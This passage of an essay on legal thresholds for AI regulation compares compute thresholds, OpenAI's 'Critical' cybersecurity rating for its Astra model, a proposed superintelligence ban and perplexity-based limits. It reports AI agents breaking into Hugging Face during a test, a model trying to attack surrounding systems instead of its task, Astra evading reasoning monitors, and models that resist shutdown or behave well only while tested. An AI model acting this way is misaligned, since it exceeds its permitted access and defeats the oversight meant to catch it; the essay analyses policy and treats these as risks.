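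Vagueness probably still contributed, because it made the date even harder to predict and gave the companies something to dispute. The case is therefore good evidence that AGI is a poor trigger for payments between companies with opposing interests, at least without an agreed test. It is much weaker evidence about triggers in public law, which are usually meant to prevent harm rather than divide revenue.

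Dates were also a good substitute for only the commercial part of the clause. Both companies can plan around payments that end in 2030, whatever AI can do by then. But the 2019 exclusion was meant to keep one profit-driven company from controlling AGI, and a date can't do that, because the danger depends on what the system can do. OpenAI can now license its technology to others, which reduces Microsoft's exclusive control. But if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to use it, and no board or panel will have to decide whether Microsoft should have that licence.

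## Do law and accountability need a fixed threshold?

OpenAI and Microsoft could use dates to settle most of what they had to, but a government that wants to prevent harm has to tie duties to something about AI systems or the companies that build them. Lawyers distinguish two ways of doing this. A *rule* sets a threshold in advance, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A *standard* states the aim and leaves someone to judge each case afterwards, like a law against careless driving.

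### Why the law uses birthdays

People grow up gradually, but in England they gain the right to vote and to sign binding contracts on their 18th birthday. When Parliament lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1969, it decided where adult rights and duties should start, and it didn't need evidence that young people had suddenly begun to mature three years earlier.

Law sometimes needs a fixed threshold even when the underlying change is gradual. Customers grow up gradually, but a shopkeeper needs to know whether selling wine to the one at the till is legal. It is unfair to punish the shopkeeper if nobody could have known that beforehand, and a rule that customers be "mature enough to drink" would leave most shopkeepers guessing.

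A threshold is also harder to argue away if people agree on it early. If a company has already spent billions of dollars on a model when it decides whether the model is too dangerous to release, its managers will find arguments for release more persuasive than they would have two years before. They have less reason to skew the threshold if they commit to it before they know which model will cross it or which company will build that model.

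The law sets different ages for different purposes. In England, children can be held criminally responsible at 10 and can drive at 17. Some decisions have no fixed age. Since the Gillick case in 1985, an English child under 16 has been able to consent to medical treatment if the doctor judges that the child understands it well enough. Doctors can make this judgment because they see patients one at a time, but officials at a polling station couldn't interview every voter.

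Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, made this point in general terms in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are preferable when the same question comes up very often. By that reasoning, AI is closer to the doctor's case than to the polling station's, because only a few companies release frontier models (the most capable of their time), and each releases a handful a year. Governments could examine them individually. That weakens one reason for fixed lines, but companies would still need advance notice of what the law requires, and they would still be tempted to argue once they had spent the money.

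### How lines go wrong

Age works well as a legal threshold partly because people can't control it, while most other quantities are easier to control. French firms long faced extra duties once they had 50 employees, and economists found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

Nvidia has already designed an AI chip to fall just under a legal threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600 and was otherwise much the same chip. This was legal, but a year later the government rewrote the rule. Designing a product to fall just under a threshold is bad when the product keeps the danger the threshold was meant to limit. It can also serve the rule's purpose, as when a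 car maker cuts emissions to qualify for a lower tax.

Thresholds also go out of date, and models below them can still cause harm. A small, cheap model can help a fraudster or give terrible advice to a teenager, and a threshold for the world's largest models addresses neither. This is a good objection to having only one threshold but a weaker objection to having any, because other laws can deal with fraud and bad products whatever the size of the model. The EU AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, no matter how much computing power went into the system.

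### Thresholds based on training compute

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have all set legal thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. None of them has made a legal duty depend on whether a system is AGI.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
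| Company size | Any | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
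| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

As of December 2026, companies already have to obey the European and Californian laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

One great advantage of compute over any test of ability is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training, so its duties can begin before there is a model to test. Compute is also a single number, and a developer would find it hard to hide a large error in it because the chips and electricity are so expensive.

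For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it trains on. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

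6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Under EU law, this model is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. California doesn't class it as a frontier model, because it used less than an eighth of the compute needed to trigger the state's duties.

Suppose another company finds a better training method and builds an equally capable model with half the compute. That is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. The two models can do the same good and harm, but only the less efficient company has to notify anyone.

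Such improvements are routine. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* is one attempt to measure how much of AI's progress comes from better software, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then after a little over two years developers could match a model just above California's threshold using less than 10²⁵ operations.

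A single fixed compute threshold can't suit every kind of danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2026, so the threshold becomes too lax as it lets more and more such models through. When the danger comes from being ahead of others' defences, as with hacking, an old capability may matter less once defenders have better tools, and the same threshold could be too strict.

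The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. California's definition includes this kind of later training. But none of the three laws counts the computing power that customers use to run a finished model, although models that reason for longer often do better.

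European legislators anticipated some of these problems. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European threshold therefore determines when regulators look at a model, and a separate standard guides what they do next. That seems a sensible use for a measure that is easy to check but only loosely connected to harm.

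SB 53 also gives some legal force to thresholds that companies write themselves. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. Where companies set their thresholds therefore matters more than when the thresholds were only promises.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

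OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets levels for several kinds of risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks that use them.
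- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra reached the level, the first model to do so.

The evidence combined tests and expert judgment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and operating system,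 and it built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file.

The definition still left OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a company that wanted a lower rating could have said so. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. It had also acted on 7 August, when it only lacked proof that Astra was below the threshold. This is a good way to handle an unclear threshold, because a developer that waits for proof will have kept a dangerous model under ordinary precautions for weeks.

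It may also become hard to avoid. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that AI companies justify their releases partly by arguing that a model's risk can't exceed some level, and warns that they are running out of tests that can support this argument. If a model scores 60% on ExploitBench, for example, the score suggests where its ability ends, but at 100% we know only that the limit is somewhere beyond the test.

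The rating changed how OpenAI handled the model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated Astra and similar models more strictly, encrypted their checkpoints (copies saved during training), and monitored everything they did, including their written reasoning. The models also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

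Some precautions had causes other than the rating. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the company used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to see whether Astra would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

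OpenAI also decided whether its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders have more reason to worry about that decision. One of the main safeguards is monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers pushed it to. The company responds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often. Both findings can be true, and weighing them requires judgment. The threshold made OpenAI assess its safeguards before release, but no independent party judged that assessment.

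Fried reported the rating and Brockman's AGI declaration in the same article. The rating had kept OpenAI's staff busy for weeks, whereas the declaration created no duties for anyone, now that the Microsoft clause was gone. One reason for the difference is that developers can respond to "can break into well-protected computers" by isolating the model, monitoring it, and restricting who can use it for hacking. It isn't clear what the equivalent safeguard would be for "can do most of what people do".

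That is a good argument for having several specific triggers instead of a general one. But someone has to think of each danger beforehand, and if a model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody has listed, no trigger applies to it. This is why some people still want a limit on general capability.

### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the strictest limit. Sanders announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the week Astra launched. It has not become law, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its support as uncertain.

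Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second definition is very close to common definitions of AGI, because AI only has to match people to meet it. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

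If this bill were law, a company that announced "Welcome to the AGI era" would seem to be admitting a violation. Companies that now have a commercial reason to declare AGI early would have a much stronger reason never to declare it. They would argue that a system able to do nearly everything people do still fell short on something, and with a definition this broad, they would usually find something. The bill would therefore depend on who else could decide whether a system was AGI. Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency with an expert advisory board, and would pause advanced AI development until the agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

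The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Common Dreams reports that the ban would extend to programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to Sanders and Casar's summary.

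Traits like these are easier to test for than "superintelligence", because an inspector can check them one at a time without settling what general intelligence is. But the scope of a law depends heavily on whether it covers what a system *can* do or what it *does*. Almost any agent that can edit files and run commands could interfere with a program meant to shut it down, just as almost any office worker could unplug the security cameras. A ban on the ability might therefore cover most of today's useful agents. A ban on systems that resist shutdown in tests would be much narrower, though a model that recognised the test might behave well until it was over. The same distinction applies to Astra, which can carry out cyberattacks but usually refuses to. It refused 91.5% of the time on OpenAI's set of attempts to trick it into helping.

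### Anthony Aguirre's limits

In *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre locates the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". At present only people combine the three traits.

Developers could therefore stay below the threshold and still build powerful AI. A company could build a superhuman system for designing proteins, or a broad and clever assistant that leaves decisions to people. Aguirre would welcome developers avoiding the threshold by leaving out one of the three properties, so gaming is less of a problem than it is for the French employment rules. However, all three properties are matters of degree, and an assistant can gradually become autonomous as it gains small permissions.

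Aguirre therefore adds hard numerical limits. He would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If a recent chip can do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible, 100,000 of them would run at Aguirre's speed limit and reach his training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. His limits would thus stop companies within a factor of a few of where they are now.

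Compute caps are easy to state and fairly easy to check, because advanced chips are expensive and only a few companies make them. But as with every compute threshold, each improvement in software lets developers get more out of 10²⁷ operations, so a cap meant to keep AI below some level of ability would have to come down over time. Companies would presumably fight each reduction.

### Limits measured by perplexity

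In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they could help its competitors.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, researchers look at the tokens that really came next in a text the model hasn't seen:

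log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

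That admission is his reason for wanting a general limit. He also expects current methods of checking model safety to get worse. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he suggests that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would also agree on exactly what they must achieve before exceeding it, such as developing a successor to today's monitoring of models' reasoning.

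Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The threshold would then depend partly on readiness, so the same model could be over the limit in one year and under it in another. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

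Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Limits that move also lose some of the benefit of a line set beforehand, because companies would negotiate the next limit when they had a model ready to cross it. Pachocki's version reduces this problem if developers write down the conditions for raising a limit when they set it.

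An important advantage of perplexity over compute as a yardstick is that it reflects training efficiency. If a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the same compute, its perplexity falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, who calls it a natural measure for setting limits.

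Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and for each model the values of −ln(probability) add up to 910. If one model splits the text into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,600, its log-perplexity is 0.57, and it seems well past a limit of 0.70 that the first has only just reached. Researchers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a shared set of texts that none of the companies had trained on.

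A more serious flaw is that perplexity measures a model only after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning. By METR's measure, the tasks they could do went from ones that take people minutes to ones that take hours. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed this improvement.

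Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent scores, praised Pachocki for sharing his and offered to work on common measures. But he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

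The last of these is the most worrying because it would arise even if companies obeyed the limit honestly. A developer that had reached the limit on prediction would put its extra computing power into the stage of training that the limit doesn't measure. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a remedy, such as tests of finished models, but those tests have all the usual problems. A limit that combined both kinds of measurement would be harder to game than either kind alone, but also harder to agree on.

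Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If he is right, any particular number would be a guess about danger. A limit could still be useful, since Parliament couldn't have shown that 18 was a better age limit than 17 or 19 either. But people have long experience with 18-year-olds, and none yet with a model that has a log-perplexity of 0.6.

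### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

A company that judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold bears only part of the harm if it wrongly decides that the model hasn't, because most of that harm falls on other people. If it wrongly decides that the model has, the company itself loses time and money on safeguards it didn't need.

The developer knows the most about its own model. OpenAI's staff had evidence about Astra's hacking skills weeks before anyone outside could have tested the finished model, and they rated it "Critical" although this delayed the launch. This suggests that self-declaration can work, but it came just after an embarrassing break-in, and saying that a model is so skilled it must be restricted has some publicity value. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research,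 nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to decide whether they had.

Penalties for violations differ widely between California and Europe. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the largest Californian fine for a single violation would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. A European fine of 3% would be $300 million.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular answer, but they usually need the company's permission to see the model. METR could publish its review of Sol only after OpenAI's staff had approved the text. Companies that can choose their evaluators may also prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to much debt that soon became worthless. An evaluator with guaranteed access and a duty to the public as well as to the client would be more trustworthy.

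Only public bodies can force a company to stop, and their officials answer to courts and elected politicians, but in 2026 they mostly lacked that power or could use it only late. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports Brockman's statement that the US government reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. That review is voluntary and, under its express terms, does not amount to clearance, so no official would have to answer for approving Astra. In the EU, the Commission can begin its own evaluations only once a model is on the market, so it cannot evaluate a model that a company keeps for itself. California does a little better, because large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

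At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. Altman and Pachocki have asked for a stronger measure, an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

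A public body with the final say needs some knowledge that doesn't come from the companies it regulates. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before the regulator grounded the aircraft. Drug regulation is a better model. The manufacturer pays for and runs the trials because it knows the drug, but it has to follow rules, and the regulator can check that it does. The regulator then decides whether the drug goes on sale. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to notify the regulator as soon as it couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did publicly in August. Evaluators with guaranteed access would then test the model, and a named public authority would make the decision and publish its reasons.

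Accountability after an accident depends much less on a fixed threshold. A court can ask whether a company took reasonable care without knowing whether its model was AGI, or "Critical", or above 10²⁵ operations. Aguirre would make developers of systems that combine his three properties pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Under either rule, the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be cautious about dangers that no legislator has listed. But the threat only works for harms that a company can afford to pay for. If a model helped to start a pandemic, the damages would be far larger than any AI company's assets.
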